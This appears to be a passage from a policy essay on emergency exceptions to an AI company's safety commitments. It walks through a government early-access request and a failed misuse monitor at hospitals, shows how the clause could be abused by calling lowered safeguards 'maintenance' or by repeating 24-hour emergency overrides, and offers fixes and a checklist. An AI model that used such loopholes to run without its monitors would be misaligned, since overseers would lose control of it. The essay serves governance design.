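Governments already influence who gets early access to a model. In June 2026, OpenAI limited the preview of GPT-5.6 Sol to a few vetted users at the US government's request (Mascellino, 2026, *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*). That request restricted access, whereas the imaginary ministry wants the company to skip a protection.

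Part 1 requires an event, but the ministry has named only a general concern and says its intelligence is secret. Under part 3, a civilian cyber agency can confirm the facts because it has seen the intelligence and won't use the model. On 5 May the agency replies that the intelligence describes a foreign developer's rapid progress but no planned attack. Part 2 excludes a rival's progress, so the request fails and the company continues its tests. Parts 4 to 8 don't apply.

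The company can still offer the ministry immediate use of the previous model, which has passed its tests. The ministry can also send specialists to help test the new model. If the tests go well, the ministry gets the new model on 24 May, 17 days later than it wanted.

The answer might change if the agency confirmed a planned attack on water supplies and a quick trial showed that only the new model could find the intruders' code. The board and the trustees could then approve access for a list of ministry staff until the tests finished. Part 4 would still require the model's weights to be protected. The public would learn within 72 hours that a government was using an untested model, but not which systems the attackers had targeted.

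The company would have to refuse even then if the commitment had no exception. Under the loose competitor clause, the foreign developer's progress might be enough to trigger the exception if its safeguards were weaker than the company's. The company could then skip the tests because of intelligence it had never seen, and release the model to every customer as well as the ministry.

No clause can override the law, so if the ministry obtained a binding order, the company would have to comply or challenge it in court. If it complied, it should report that the government compelled the early release, so that nobody mistakes the release for a precedent under the clause.

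### A monitoring system fails

At 02:00 on 14 September 2027, the system that monitors the company's model for misuse and misbehaviour stops working. The policy forbids running the model without it. But 300 hospitals use the model to check prescriptions, and they need 36 hours to arrange for staff to do the checks by hand.

At 02:30 the chief executive uses the emergency power in part 3 to keep the model running for the hospitals, and files a normal request at the same time. The evaluator confirms that the failure was an accident and that an immediate shutdown would endanger patients, which satisfies part 1. Under part 2 the company must choose the smallest relaxation that would work. The hospitals account for 2% of the model's use, so the company switches the model off for the other 98%. It also gives up the hospitals' fees until monitoring returns, which means it has less to gain from neglecting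 the monitoring system.

The floor in part 4 allows the company to keep the model running for the hospitals because it is still recording what the model does, and only the software that examines the records has failed. If the recording had stopped too, the company would have had to switch the model off for the hospitals as well. That would be harsh, and that risk gives hospitals a good reason to keep a backup that doesn't depend on one developer.

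Under part 5, people take over some of the monitoring. The hospitals send 400,000 requests a day, and 40 reviewers reading 100 each can cover 1% of them. If a fault affected 300 requests, a random 1% sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. It would probably miss a fault that occurred only once.

By 18:00 the board and the trustees have approved the request. Their approval lasts until 14:00 the next day, when the hospitals will be ready to manage without the model. The company repairs the monitoring system before then, and the evaluator confirms at 11:00 on 15 September that it works. By that time the model has run without normal monitoring for 33 hours. The company then runs the repaired system on the logs from that period. It has already told its regulator, as part 7 requires, and tells the public by 17 September. The review under part 8 must establish whether the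 company ignored earlier warnings about the monitoring system.

A policy with no exception would have required the company to switch the model off at 02:00, with no time for the hospitals to prepare. In practice, staff might have left it running and described the failure as maintenance. The loose competitor clause would have produced the same result, because no rival was involved.

### How a hostile lawyer would use the clause

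The easiest way to abuse the clause is to claim that it doesn't apply. Part 1 limits when the company may "lower a safeguard" but doesn't define lowering, so a lawyer could describe three weeks without monitoring as maintenance, or a weaker filter as an upgrade.

The chief executive's emergency power is almost as easy to abuse. The chief executive could lower a safeguard for 24 hours, restore it for one hour and keep repeating this without approval from the board or the trustees. The safeguard would then be down 96% of the time.

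Two additions close most of these gaps:

- In part 1: "A safeguard counts as lowered if, for more than four hours in any week, it stops or detects less than the company's latest published report describes."
- In part 3: "The chief executive may act alone only once for each event and twice in any year."

The first addition will delay some useful work. Suppose the company updates its filters 200 times a year, and one update in ten lets slightly more through, often because it repairs a filter that was blocking legitimate users. Those 20 updates don't meet the trigger, so the company would have to publish a revised description of the filter before each one. If that takes a week, staff at a poison control centre could wait a week for a repair that the company might have made the same day. The company would also have a reason to describe its safeguards vaguely, to leave itself room to weaken them,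 so the evaluator should check the descriptions too.

The second addition could hurt the hospitals. If the monitoring system failed again on 17 September for the same reason, the chief executive could not decide alone to keep the model running. The hospitals might lose the model for up to 48 hours while the board and the trustees decided, although members on call could answer much sooner.

### A checklist for judging someone else's clause

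1. Could the company have used the clause for any of its last three product launches? If so, the trigger is too loose.
2. Does the company have to show that lowering the safeguard would reduce the harm, or only that an emergency exists?
3. Can someone with nothing to gain refuse the request, and do they have to answer by a deadline?
4. Which protections stay in place whatever happens, and does a definition elsewhere in the policy weaken them?
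5. If nobody does anything on the last day, does the safeguard come back?
6. Could the company make the same change under another name, such as maintenance?
7. How many days could pass before the public found out?
8. Has the company rehearsed the procedure? It can do this in an afternoon by sending the deciders a realistic emergency and a commercial request disguised as one, without telling them which is which. It should record how long they take to answer and whether they reject the disguised request. Engineers should also practise lifting a filter for a short list of users on a test system and putting it back.
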